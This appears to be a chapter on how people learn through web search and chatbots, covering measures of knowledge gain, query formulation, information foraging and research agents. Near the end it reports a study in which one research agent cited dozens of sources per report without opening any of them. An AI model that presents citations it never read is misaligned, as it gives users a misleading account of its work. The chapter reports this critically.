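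Essays and summaries let people show anything they learned, including things the researchers did not expect, but they are hard to score. In 2013 Wilson and Wilson proposed separate scores for the quality of the facts, the connections between them and signs of critical thinking. A student who lists ten correct facts about osmosis could do well on the first and get nothing on the other two. In a 2020 study of people learning how thunderstorms form, Pardi and colleagues were stricter and counted a concept only if the writer related it to another. No scoring scheme fully removes the advantage of people who write well, or gives people credit for knowledge they don't write down.

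For controversial topics, researchers sometimes measure learning by counting the arguments people give. Demaree and colleagues (2020) had people search on a phone or a laptop and then write arguments for and against nuclear power as a response to climate change. Two graders agreed on more than 90% of the arguments, which is unusually high agreement for essays. Counting only the arguments a person had not listed before the search would measure gain. But people can repeat an argument without understanding it, and five weak arguments score higher than two strong ones.

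Concept maps, in which people draw labelled links between ideas, show how someone's knowledge fits together. *A Triangulation Perspective for Search as Learning* (Bhattacharya and Gwizdka, 2021) describes an established scoring scheme that gives 1 point for each correct link, 5 for each valid level of hierarchy, 10 for each significant link between branches (a cross-link) and 1 for each example. A map of osmosis with six correct links, two levels, one cross-link and two examples would score 6 + 10 + 10 + 2 = 28. The cross-link adds more points than the six ordinary links combined, so the score depends heavily on what graders consider significant.

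Bhattacharya and Gwizdka suggest comparing a person's map before and after the search with an expert's map. This would identify people whose maps become less like the expert's. In their example, someone correctly guesses that a brown spot on their wrist is a burn from cooking oil, searches for it, and concludes that it is skin cancer. If learning were measured by counting new facts, that search might be classed as a success.

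All of these measures interrupt people, but software can record behavioural traces, such as queries, clicks and reading time, from thousands of searches without interrupting anyone. One measure based on these traces, query complexity, is log(*N* / *N*q), where *N* is the number of people doing the task and *N*q is the number who typed a particular query. If all 50 people doing a task type "osmosis", that query scores log 1, or zero, and if only five type "water potential gradient", that query scores log 10. Chi and colleagues found in 2016 that scores rose later in the session and took this as a sign of learning, but people also type unusual queries when they are good at searching or have wandered off the topic.

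Behavioural traces correlate only weakly with test scores. *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018) reports correlations between several behaviours and two measures of knowledge. The total number of clicks on results had correlations of −0.01 and 0.06, and session length was no more strongly correlated. Active time spent on the pages had the strongest correlations of these three, at 0.24 and 0.13, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people.

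In *Evaluating Knowledge Gain in Search Environments*, Tibau, da Silva and colleagues tried to improve on single traces with a browser plug-in that calculates a score from clicks, the rank of the clicked results and the overlap between successive queries. The score correlated with test results at 0.62, but only five people took part, doing three tasks each. Estimating a correlation takes many more people. The researchers defend the sample size by pointing out that five users are enough to find most faults in an interface, which is a different problem. The plug-in would also give the same score whether or not someone understood the page they opened.

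Traces are also less useful for comparing manual with automated searches, because a student who reads a chatbot's answer may leave one query and no clicks, however much they learn.

### From scores to gains

Researchers who test people before and after a search usually calculate one of two figures:

Absolute gain = score after − score before

Normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

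Suppose a student scores 3 out of 10 before searching and 6 afterwards. The absolute gain is 3 points. The normalised gain divides this by the 7 points the student could have gained, giving about 0.43. A classmate who goes from 7 to 9 has a smaller absolute gain (2 points) but a larger normalised gain (2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67), so which student appears to have learned more depends on the formula.

Neither figure shows that the search caused the improvement, because people may do better on the second test by remembering the questions or making lucky guesses. Only a comparison with others who took both tests under different conditions can separate these effects from the effect of the search.

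Normalising allows for the fact that people who already know a lot have less room to improve, but it works badly near the top of the scale. A drop from 9 to 7 gives a normalised gain of −2, which cancels the gains of four students like the first. If someone starts with a perfect score, the formula divides by zero.

Some researchers avoid negative numbers by counting every loss as zero, which biases the measured gain upward. *Understanding user search processes across varying cognitive levels* awards a point when an answer changes from wrong or unknown to right, and nothing otherwise. Someone who learns nothing and guesses at ten true-or-false questions before and after searching will, on average, change 2.5 answers from wrong to right and appear to have gained 2.5 points. Under the absolute formula, the 2.5 answers that change from right to wrong would cancel this gain.

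Even when the arithmetic is sound, a test given only at the end will make a tool look more effective than it is if the group using it knew more at the start. Researchers can recruit only beginners, check that the groups start with similar knowledge, or adjust for earlier scores, but a pre-test is safer than assuming that everyone is a beginner. Prior knowledge also affects when people learn. In a 2020 study, Roy and colleagues tested searchers at regular intervals and found that beginners gained more near the start of the session and experts more near the end. A short time limit would therefore have made the experts look like slow learners.

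### Delayed tests and transfer

A test given right after a search cannot measure retention. Urgo and Arguello recommend waiting at least 24 hours, because the largest loss of new knowledge happens within the first day. When a study uses both an immediate and a delayed test, people can confuse how much a group forgot with how much it still knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score straight after searching (out of 10) | 8 | 6 |
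| Score a week later | 6 | 5 |
| Points lost | 2 | 1 |
| Share of first score lost | 25% | 17% |

Group B forgot less, both in points and as a share of what it knew, but Group A still knew more after a week, by one point, so A's tool left people better informed. The loss figures measure only how well knowledge lasts once people have it, and they favor tools that teach little, since someone who learned nothing has nothing to forget. Working out how much of the later score came from the search also requires the score from before it. If both groups started at 3, A kept a gain of 3 points and B a gain of 2.

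Qiu and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who searched through a conversational interface lost less information over a few days than people who used an ordinary one. They defined loss as the number of questions a person answered correctly right after the search but incorrectly later. Readers cannot tell from that number alone which group knew more at the end.

An immediate test is a form of retrieval practice, so it may help people remember what they would otherwise have forgotten by the delayed test. Testing some participants only after the delay would avoid this. Participants must also take the delayed test without the tool, or it will measure what they can look up. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), which compared AI and search tools in a taught course, gave students quizzes with no outside help and another test three weeks after the last task. The later test covered the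 broader subject and did not repeat the tasks.

A test of transfer measures whether a student can use knowledge in a new situation. For example, a student who has learned how Bernoulli's principle (that pressure falls where a fluid speeds up) helps explain an aeroplane's lift might have to explain a curveball in baseball. The new situation can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, medium, or whether the student works alone or with others, and a student may manage one kind of change but fail at another. The task is harder if nobody says which principle to use, because the student then has to recognise that Bernoulli's is relevant. Transfer questions are also a good way to test what a student has learned from a ready-made explanation, since the student cannot answer them by repeating a comparison that a chatbot wrote.

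Few studies have measured retention or transfer. Urgo and Arguello reviewed 40 studies in 2022 and named two that tested retention and two that tested transfer. One of these studies tested both, and the two transfer studies were about vocabulary. In their 2025 book, they add a couple of retention studies but still describe transfer as largely unexplored. Short studies are common in neighbouring fields as well. Bhattacharya and Gwizdka cite an analysis of 1,014 user studies from a 2020 conference on human-computer interaction, more than 85% of which observed people for a day or less.

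### When a study finds no difference

Researchers usually call a difference between tools statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the tools were equal. A non-significant result does not show that the tools are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

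If using a chatbot lowered learners' scores by 1 point on a 10-point test, and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a study with 20 people in each group would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 64 people in each group.

The range of plausible differences is more informative than whether the difference is statistically significant. If the groups of 20 differ by half a point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.8, so the chatbot could be slightly helpful or quite harmful. If groups of 500 differ by 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.35. Researchers who had decided in advance that anything under half a point was too small to matter could reasonably conclude that the tools were equivalent for that test.

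Delayed tests are especially prone to this problem because people drop out. *Ready Student One* (2019), a study of learning in virtual reality, compared three conditions and found no significant difference either straight after the activity or about four months later. Judging by the reported statistics, the first comparison included 172 people but the second only 54, or about 18 per condition, so the later result is much weaker evidence that the conditions were equally good. There was also little learning left to compare, since average scores had risen from 34% to 59% and then fallen to 39%, although the people who returned may not have been typical.

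A similar caution applies when one test finds a difference and another does not. Urgo and Arguello found no significant difference right after a search between people who had set learning goals and people who had not, but the goal-setters did better a week later. Setting goals may have helped people remember what they learned, or it may have helped them learn slightly more from the start, by too little for the first test to detect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how much each group's scores changed between the two tests.

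## Identifying a gap and forming a question

People who set learning goals before they search are deliberately doing the first of the four steps, which is noticing what they do not know and turning it into a question. Some people can notice a gap but cannot turn it into a question. A student can also have a good question without noticing a gap, for example by copying it from a worksheet. Noticing a gap depends on metacognition, which means watching and steering one's own thinking.

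### Asking about something unknown

Vakkari's talk *Information Search Patterns in Complex Tasks*, first given in 2018, describes a person's knowledge of a topic as a set of concepts and the relations between them. Someone starting a complex task lacks some of both, so they have to start with the words they know and hope that the results contain better ones. On this view, people search at first mainly to learn how to think about the topic, and look for supporting facts later.

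Wording also affects what people find. Vakkari describes a 2003 study of students at the start of a writing task. The more fully they expressed their own concepts as query terms, the more useful references they found, whatever search tactics they used. Beginners have fewer concepts to express, so they are at a disadvantage when they most need help.

People change how they write queries as they come to understand a topic. At first they swap one concept for another to see what turns up, so the biology student might try "osmosis salt" and then "osmosis concentration". Later they try to put the whole idea into one query, using narrower terms and synonyms.

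### One searcher's route to a better query

*Lessons from the Journey* (Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the logs of a popular search engine. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the log recorded only queries and clicks.

| Query | Page opened | What the searcher seems to know by now |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wireless signal | None | The symptom |
| How to expand wifi range | A page on a repeater shop's website | Distance may be the problem |
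| Wifi repeater how to | None | A device called a repeater may help |
| Wifi repeater tutorial | A forum thread | They need instructions for using one |
| How to boost wifi signal | A how-to article | There may be other solutions |

The word "repeater" first appears in the third query, right after the visit to the shop's website. By then the searcher has probably learned that limited range can cause a weak signal and that a device exists to extend it. The query has changed from a complaint to a question that a shop assistant could answer. But the searcher may still not know how a repeater works, or whether a thick wall is the real cause. The word is absent from the last query, and we cannot tell from the log whether the person had given up on repeaters or was just comparing options.

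Many searchers seem to pick up words in this way. In sessions where people wanted to learn how to do something, 44% of the words they added to their queries had appeared on a page they had just viewed for at least 30 seconds. About 23% had appeared in the extracts on the previous results page, and roughly half had appeared in neither place. The words in queries also became more advanced during a session, judging by the age at which native speakers usually learn them.

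A word can appear on a page without the searcher noticing it. For *An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation*, Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran (2015) tracked the eyes of ten students during 30 searches, mostly on biomedical topics. Of all the words the students added to their queries, 43% had appeared on earlier pages, but the students had looked at only 21% of the added words there. When search logs show that an added word appeared on an earlier page, the match may therefore be a coincidence about half the time.

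Vocabulary also grows over longer periods. *Changes of search terms and tactics while writing a research proposal* followed 22 psychology students who searched the same database at the beginning and end of a seminar. They used more specific terms the second time, but they could just as easily have learned those terms from the seminar as from searching.

Urgo and Arguello point out that technical words in queries may result from learning rather than cause it. If so, a tool that supplies the technical words will not supply the understanding that usually comes with them. They also describe a 2015 study in which fifth graders searched for videos about animal courtship. The children who used more query words in total tended to learn less, and the more successful ones had searched for "animal courtship" or "courtship behaviors".

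Most of the learning in the wifi example probably happened while the searcher was reading between queries. A tool that went straight from "weak wireless signal" to a repeater tutorial would save time but remove a reason to read. Eickhoff and colleagues warned in 2014 that people might learn less as search engines improved and required less hunting around.

### How a chatbot changes the step

A chatbot lets people ask before they have the right words. The student who thinks osmosis seems backwards can type "why does water go to the salty side, isn't that the wrong way round?" A good reply supplies the missing concept, that water is scarcer on the salty side. This comes close to what Belkin and colleagues proposed in 1982.

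To answer a vague question, the chatbot has to guess what the student means. The same question could come from a student who thinks that salt attracts water or from one who has misread a diagram. If the chatbot answers the most likely interpretation, it may not correct the student's actual misunderstanding, and the student may not realise this.

Chatbots also keep track of the conversation, and some draw on earlier chats, so a student can write "same question, but for diffusion" without repeating the background. This is convenient, but people sometimes discover that they have misunderstood a problem when they have to restate it from the beginning, and a chatbot gives them less reason to restate it.

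Finally, chatbots often suggest the next question. Search engines have long suggested queries too, mostly ones popular with other users. A chatbot can base its suggestion on what the student has just asked, so the suggestion is more likely to be relevant. It may be one the student could never have thought of. But the student can accept it by typing "yes", without working out why it is worth asking.

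### Longer questions, similar essays

Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, compared how students queried ChatGPT and Google, and whether this affected what they learned. Twenty university students, most studying business subjects, each learned about the internet with one tool and the power grid with the other. The researchers varied which tool was paired with which topic, and the order. For each topic, students wrote an essay from what they already knew, spent up to ten minutes with the tool, and wrote another essay with their notes open. The version of Google they used did not yet show AI answers, and ChatGPT did not retrieve web pages.

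Students wrote an average of 10.5 words per message to ChatGPT and 5.3 per Google query. They also gave ChatGPT instructions about its output 12 times and referred back to its earlier answers 11 times. No one did either with Google. Divekar and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT users showed more awareness of their knowledge gaps and expressed them more fully.

Two science teachers graded the essays from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including accuracy, depth and organisation, without knowing which tool each student had used. Essays improved with both tools, and the final versions scored about the same on every quality except accuracy, which averaged 4.1 with ChatGPT and 3.6 with Google. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and one such result can easily arise by chance when researchers compare seven grades separately.

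The study was too small to show that the tools were equally good. Based on the reported statistics, the real difference in total score could be up to about half a standard deviation in either direction. Students also had their notes in front of them and took no later test, so the essays are weak evidence of what they would remember.

Richer questions did not produce better essays. To explain this, Divekar and colleagues suggest that students using ChatGPT put more effort into working out what they needed to know and less into combining sources. The gain from the first might then have offset the loss from the second. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not measure effort.

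The longer messages may have been a weak sign of self-awareness. The ChatGPT messages scored higher on a measure of varied vocabulary (2.02 against 1.59), but that measure divides the number of different words by the square root of twice the total number of words. If no words are repeated, a five-word query scores √(5 ÷ 2), or about 1.58, and a ten-word message scores √(10 ÷ 2), or about 2.24. Length alone could therefore explain the higher score.

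The kinds of request students made are not very convincing evidence either. Asking for a simpler explanation is a fairly clear way to admit a gap, and students did so 15 times with ChatGPT and 7 times with Google, but these requests made up similar shares of all the features the researchers coded (13% and 12%). One of the references to earlier answers was a request to turn everything so far into a "flowing, cohesive essay", which hands over synthesis and reveals no gap. People using Google can also act on a gap without typing anything, by leaving a page that is too technical and opening another. Students using Google visited more than five websites on average.

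Rewriting a prompt is similarly hard to interpret. As *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) notes, students may rewrite a prompt to correct course, but they may also change it repeatedly without working out what is wrong with the answer.

### Setting goals before asking

*The Effects of Goal-setting on Learning during Information Seeking with Generative AI* (Urgo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more from a chatbot if they first decide what they want to know. The researchers divided 120 American adults into four groups of 30 and asked them to learn about diffusion and osmosis, supposedly to help a relative prepare for a biology exam. Everyone used a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

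| Group | Notes | Related web results |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Text editor | No |
| Web | Text editor | Yes |
| Goals | Subgoal Manager | No |
| Goals and web | Subgoal Manager | Yes |

The Subgoal Manager is a tool for setting goals and taking notes under each one. People using it had to write at least three goals before they started. According to an instructional video they watched, a good goal includes an action, the information needed, a measure of success and a rough time limit. An example would be "Spend ten minutes finding out why raisins swell in water, until I can explain it in three sentences."

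Participants took the Osmosis and Diffusion Conceptual Assessment before and straight after the task, and those who came back a week later took it again. The two groups that set goals had larger normalised gains straight after the task, but the difference was not significant among the 107 people who returned. The researchers reported no benefit to learning from the web results.

In Urgo and Arguello's earlier experiment with an ordinary search engine, goal-setters did better only on the later test, so the two studies found the benefit at different times. Urgo and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice test may have missed some of what people remembered. The benefit may also have lasted but become too small to detect. Since everyone had the chatbot, the newer experiment cannot show whether chatting is better or worse than searching.

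Goal-setters wrote shorter notes, pasted less text into them and found the task harder. They spent no longer with the chatbot, but they had already spent about five minutes on their goals. Choosing their own gaps may have helped them learn, or the extra time thinking about the topic may have been enough. The video's advice on goals could also have contributed.

### Which prompts hand over the thinking

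The researchers also classified all 1,139 requests that people sent to the chatbot, and a request could count as more than one type. Jaime Arguello, one of the researchers, later sorted several of the types into three groups at a workshop (Liu, Hoeber and colleagues, 2026, *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search*). The table combines his groups with the percentages from the experiment.

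| Type of request | Share of requests | Arguello's view |
|---|---|---|
| Explain something in depth | 23.8% | Much like a web search |
| Give examples | 10.6% | Much like a web search |
| Define a concept | 9.9% | Much like a web search |
| Clear up a specific confusion | 16.2% | Well suited to a chatbot |
| Test my knowledge | 7.6% | Well suited to a chatbot |
| Check a hypothesis | 6.6% | Well suited to a chatbot |
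| Explain how concepts differ | 8.6% | Perhaps better done by the learner |
| Suggest what to learn | 6.4% | Perhaps better done by the learner |
| Shorten or reformat an answer | 6.3% | Perhaps better done by the learner |

Hypothesis checks and tests probably help people learn. A person who asks "So osmosis is a type of diffusion?" has already connected the two ideas and is checking whether the connection is correct. A person who asks for a quiz gets retrieval practice. But someone who asks "What is important to know?" relies on the chatbot to identify the gaps in their knowledge.

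But Urgo and colleagues did not test whether people who sent particular kinds of request learned more, and their results only partly fit Arguello's sorting. Goal-setters, who did better on the immediate test, asked less often what they should learn. They also asked more often for examples and for the differences between concepts, though Arguello lists finding such differences as work that learners should perhaps do themselves.

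The same request can serve different purposes. Someone who has just realised that osmosis and diffusion sound alike may ask how they differ to check their own answer, while someone else may want a paragraph to paste. Urgo and colleagues found that people often asked for examples of one concept and then of the other, apparently to compare the two themselves. We cannot tell from a count of prompt types how much people thought before asking or after reading the reply.

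### Voicing a gap or being given one

These studies offer some support for the optimistic view that chat makes it easier to voice gaps in knowledge. In the goal-setting experiment, about one request in six was about a specific point of confusion, such as whether the sea is saltier at the bottom. A short web query often cannot express such a point. Divekar and colleagues add that people find it uncomfortable to admit ignorance to another person and may be more willing to admit it to a chatbot, though their experiment did not test this.

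The pessimistic reading is that the chatbot determines for learners what their gaps are. Learners openly asked it to do so in only 6.4% of requests, but every answer also includes some things and leaves others out. Liu and colleagues also report a worry from the workshop that a system which answers very specific requests gives people fewer chances to come across "unknown unknowns". In an eight-day diary study, ChatGPT users did begin with narrower questions. For example, someone searching for wifi advice might see an article about interference and realise that distance was not the problem. Someone who asks a chatbot how to install a repeater may get excellent instructions without finding out that a repeater is the wrong solution.

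Letting someone else choose what matters is sometimes reasonable. A beginner cannot list the important ideas in a subject they have never studied, but they can find them in a textbook's table of contents. Unlike a table of contents, a chatbot's list can depend on what the student asks, so a student who starts from a misconception may get a list organised around it.

The better reading probably depends on how much the learner has done before asking. Someone who has noticed a contradiction but cannot name it loses little by letting a chatbot word it, and may avoid a lot of frustration. The chatbot helps less if the learner has not noticed anything wrong, because they have no reason to question a plausible answer. In another 2023 experiment by Urgo and Arguello with ordinary search, people learned most when they had the Subgoal Manager and set their own goals, which is a reason to make a first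 attempt before asking for suggestions.

Urgo and Arguello propose a way to get help with noticing a gap as well. A student would give the chatbot an assignment, explain what they think it requires, and ask what they have missed. They could also explain a concept this way. For example, a student might write that water moves towards the salt because salt attracts it. The chatbot could then correct that specific mistake, which the student might never have thought to ask about.

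## Finding material

A student who types "why does water move towards salt" into a search engine gets a page of links. They scan the titles and extracts, open a page, follow a link from it, and go back when the linked page turns out to be about water softeners. Their next query is often different because of what they have just learned.

The matching approach that Belkin and colleagues criticised left most of this out, because it assumed that a person's question stayed the same throughout the search. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) objected that in real searches each new piece of information can change the question as well as its wording. People also collect useful material a little at a time, at every stage. Bates compared this to picking huckleberries and called it berrypicking. Louise was berrypicking when a useless storm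 video prompted her to add "friction" to her query.

Bates described six common ways of finding material. People follow an author's footnotes back to earlier works, look up later works that cite a useful one, read through several years of a central journal, browse the shelves around a useful book, search by subject, or check what else an author has written. Retrieval systems of the time concentrated on searching by subject. Abstracting journals were the main tool for subject searching, but in a survey Bates cites, more than 87% of social science academics said they got references from them only occasionally, rarely or never. They relied far more on footnotes.

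People who don't know what a subject is called can still find material on it by following footnotes. Bates guessed that people like browsing because it can turn up books that are related in unexpected ways, and because flipping through a book gives a feel for the author's approach that no subject heading conveys. Bates called for more research on these two points.

People also differ in what they do when the results are poor. Urgo and Arguello describe a study in which people who enjoy demanding thinking were more likely to write a new query, while others kept scanning the list.

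### When to leave a page

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, treated these choices as an economic problem, using models biologists had developed to explain how animals look for food. Food and information both tend to come in patches, and a forager has to decide how long to stay in each. A patch can be a database or a single web page. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) treats a results page as a patch and a new query as a move to the next patch. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) explains that people cannot see what a page contains before they open it, so they guess from clues such as its preview or ratings.

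The theory assumes that people try to get as much value as they can for their time:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

*Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014) defines R as the rate of gain, G as the total value of the information gained, T_between as the time spent finding and reaching sources, and T_within as the time spent using them. If a student gains 18 useful ideas from 4 minutes of moving between pages and 6 minutes of reading, R is 18 / (4 + 6), or 1.8 ideas per minute. What counts as useful depends on the task, which makes G hard to measure. Pirolli and Card counted the relevant documents people collected.

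Suppose, using invented numbers, that every page about osmosis yields 4 useful ideas in the first minute, 3 in the second, 2 in the third, 1 in the fourth and half an idea in the fifth. The table shows R for a student who always leaves a page after the same number of minutes, with the best rate in each column in bold.

| Minutes on each page | Ideas from each page | R if moving takes 7 minutes | R if moving takes 2 minutes | R if moving takes 30 seconds |
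|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.78 | 1.75 | **2.80** |
| 3 | 9 | 0.90 | **1.80** | 2.57 |
| 4 | 10 | **0.91** | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.91 |

The biologist Eric Charnov worked out the general rule, called the marginal value theorem. A forager should leave a patch when its current yield falls to the average for the whole search. If moving between pages takes 2 minutes, the best possible average is 1.8 ideas per minute. The third minute on a page is worth staying for because it yields 2 ideas, but the fourth yields only 1. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) derives the rule with calculus. If g(t) is the gain after t minutes in a patch and t_b is the time between patches, the average yield is R = g(t) / (t_b + t). R is highest when the current yield, g′(t), equals R.

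As moving between pages gets faster, the best time to spend on each page drops from 4 minutes to 3 and then 2. But a student following the rule would read more overall, for about 22 minutes of each hour if each move took 7 minutes and 48 minutes if it took 30 seconds. A tool that speeds up finding sources could therefore lead students to read more in total but less of each source.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide to learning. It counts the ideas a student collects, whether or not the student understands them, so by its measure a student would do better to skip a diagram that takes five minutes to understand. It also treats the time between pages as wasted, although Bates's searchers were learning during it.

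Chatbots take the trend further. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) argues that they largely remove the need to travel between patches, and that people are changing from foragers into farmers. Farming here means writing a prompt, asking for more detail, trimming the answer, removing errors and getting the result in whatever format one wants. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect farming to replace much of today's foraging, though they regard the two as complementary. They are probably right that it produces more usable text per minute, but their "yield" is the text on the screen, which may be very different from what the person learns.

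### Which search behaviour goes with learning

Urgo and Arguello reviewed studies that compared what people did during a search with how much they learned. The most consistent finding is that people who learn more spend more time on the pages they open. In one study, time per document was highly correlated with test scores. In another, longer reading times were associated with better results for both beginners and advanced students of programming, but beginners had to read for longer to do as well as the advanced students.

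Long reading times can also mean that a reader is struggling. In a 2019 eye-tracking study, Bhattacharya and Gwizdka found that people whose eyes went back over the text more often learned less, presumably because they found it hard to follow.

People who learn more also tend to open pages relevant to what they are trying to learn. The right kind of page depends on the task. In a 2018 study by Liu and Song, people did better if they used encyclopaedic sources to understand a topic and question-and-answer sites to weigh different views of it.

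The number of pages people visit seems to matter less than the number of queries they make. Palani and colleagues (2021) had design students work on problems such as how a city should prepare for autonomous vehicles. Students who visited more pages included more relevant facts in their summaries, but did not do better at synthesizing facts, evaluating them or defining the problem. Students who made more queries did better on all of these except evaluation.

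In several studies, people who used more technical queries tended to learn more, but such queries may mainly reflect what a person already knows, since an expert can use advanced terms without learning anything new. In *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions*, query complexity was among the best predictors of how much people knew at the end, while the best predictors of how much they had gained were measures of time spent on pages.

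All these findings are correlations. A motivated student may read for longer and also learn more for other reasons, such as thinking about the topic afterwards. Making a bored student keep a page open for ten minutes would probably not help them learn.

Studies in which researchers controlled the results are better evidence of cause. Collins-Thompson and colleagues (2016) gave people ready-made queries. One group got a single query, another got several, and a third got several that returned more varied results. More people in the third group learned both facts and concepts. Syed and Collins-Thompson (2017) changed a ranking algorithm to favour documents with many words the learner did not know, and people learned more vocabulary. In both studies, researchers or an algorithm did part of the finding, and doing it well improved learning.

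Variety does not always improve learning, however. When Câmara and colleagues (2021) showed searchers which subtopics they had covered so far, they explored more subtopics, but only superficially, and did not learn more.

### What a research agent does

A research agent makes the choices that foraging theory describes, but the user does not see most of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the process into four stages: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Revision happens during the middle two, and it is easier to follow as a step of its own:

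1. **Plan.** The agent breaks the request into smaller goals. For "explain how substances cross cell membranes", these might include diffusion, osmosis and transport that uses energy.
2. **Query.** It writes several searches for each goal, some broad and some narrow.
3. **Read.** It runs the searches, reads the results or opens pages, and discards what looks irrelevant or repetitive.
4. **Revise.** It uses what it has found to write better queries, and may change the plan.
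5. **Write.** It selects evidence, puts it in order and produces a report, usually with citations.

This is also berrypicking, because early finds change later queries. In the wifi search, the agent would come across the word "repeater" and change direction. The user would first see the word in the finished report, and might not realise that it answers a different question from the one they asked.

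Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents' plans were often brittle when a request was vague, and that an invented step could cause errors throughout the rest of the plan. Newer agents may plan better, but they still have to interpret vague requests.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) studied how two agents made that decision, one using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and the other Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Each agent compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, some to resilience, and some to neither. Each agent ran each prompt six times, for a total of 36 reports.

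Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth or resilience. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on that priority, so most would have seemed to do what the user wanted. But the agents judged growth differently. In the four growth reports where OpenAI's agent named a stronger company, it considered risk or predictability and chose Microsoft. In the two where Anthropic's agent named one, it judged by speed of growth and chose Alphabet. A user who read only one report could easily miss that the answer depended on a definition they had not chosen.

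The agents also looked for evidence in very different ways.

| | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opened pages | Yes | No, wrote from search results |
| Average sources cited per report | 7 | 35 |
| Different sources cited across 18 reports | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap in sources between two reports | 44% | 5% |

The OpenAI agent relied on a few documents, mostly the companies' own filings, so its reports drew on a narrow range of viewpoints. The Anthropic agent cited many more sources but opened none of them, although it had a tool to do so, and its sources usually changed almost entirely from one run to the next. This was a small study of one task, and Sharma and Suchdev point out that commercial research products may behave differently. Still, it shows that readers should not take a long list of citations as evidence that an agent read carefully or would cite the same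 sources again.

Readers of a report normally see only the sources that the agent cited. They cannot tell whether the agent rejected a page because it was unreliable or because it complicated the story. They also don't see the searches that failed, although these can be informative. If ten searches find no good evidence that a repeater fixes interference, that is a reason to doubt that it does, but the report may not mention interference.

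The spread of views is also harder to see in an agent's report. Someone scanning ten results may notice that seven recommend a repeater and three say to move the router first. That count is a crude guide to opinion, because search engines favour popular pages and websites copy one another, but it shows that people disagree. This disagreement can be missing from a report that gives only one recommendation. An agent could describe it if the user asked, and some newer agents let users follow and steer the search, but a beginner may not know there is a disagreement to ask about.

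### Are people visiting fewer web pages?

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of American browsing records and found little sign that people visit fewer websites when chatbots and AI summaries answer their questions directly.

The first dataset came from comScore, a web traffic measurement company, and included 4,394 people who began using chatbots regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. After they started, the number of different websites they visited each week rose compared with people who had not yet started. The increase shrank over time but lasted for several weeks. Their use of search engines rose at first and then declined, though these estimates were noisy. People may take up a chatbot because they have a complicated project, which would lead them to visit more websites anyway.

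The second set came from 226 paid volunteers who installed software that recorded their browsing from May 2025 onwards. Those who used chatbots did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions.

| Type of session (chatbot users) | Average websites visited | Difference from search only, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 17.1 | – |
| Chatbot only | About 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 fewer (not significant) |
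| Search and chatbot | 20.8 | 2.1 to 2.3 more |

The adjustment compares sessions by the same person and controls for their length, among other things. It removes nearly all of the large gap in websites visited between chatbot-only and search-only sessions, although a difference of about two fewer websites in chatbot-only sessions is still within the margin of error. But if a chatbot shortens sessions by making visits unnecessary, adjusting for length hides part of its effect.

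Sessions with Google's AI Overviews or similar summaries also involved more browsing. In search-only sessions, people visited an average of 17.2 websites when at least one summary appeared and 12.1 when none did. The adjusted difference, which also covered sessions with a chatbot, was 1.7 to 2.6 websites. Gholami and colleagues suggest that people may spend the time they save on further browsing, but note that Google tends to show summaries for complex questions, which require more browsing anyway. Sessions with more searches also have more chances to include a summary, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of searches.

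Chatbots did not seem to narrow the range of websites people went to next. In the five minutes after a query, people who used both tools visited an outside website about 64% of the time after using a search engine and 70% after using a chatbot. Gholami and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each website's share of these visits and summing the squares, so a score of 1 means that every visit went to one website. The scores were nearly the same, at 0.644 after searches and 0.639 after chatbot queries. They describe chatbot traffic as more dispersed, but most of the contrast they draw is with searches by people who did not use chatbots, which scored 0.674.

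Other evidence suggests that visits to websites have fallen. Gholami and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to another website. They also cite a 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues, again using comScore data, which found that people searched less and made fewer visits to certain kinds of website after adopting a chatbot. Other researchers found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after the release of ChatGPT.

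These findings do not necessarily conflict. People could visit more websites overall but fewer of the ones whose explanations a chatbot can replace. For learning, the decrease would matter more. Browsing records cannot show whether this is happening, because a session in the volunteers' data often lasted almost two hours and could include shopping and news as well as research. The comScore data also end in 2024, and people's habits may have changed since then.

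### What it costs to delegate this step

Finding material is probably the one of the four steps that people can delegate with the least loss of learning, as most of the educators' rankings implied. Reading is the behaviour most consistently associated with learning, and better results improved learning even when people had not written the queries. In the experiments by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, people who searched for information learned less than people who were given it. Delegation also frees time. According to Bryant, military intelligence analysts are widely believed to spend most of their time collecting information, which leaves less for making sense of it, although nobody has a firm estimate.

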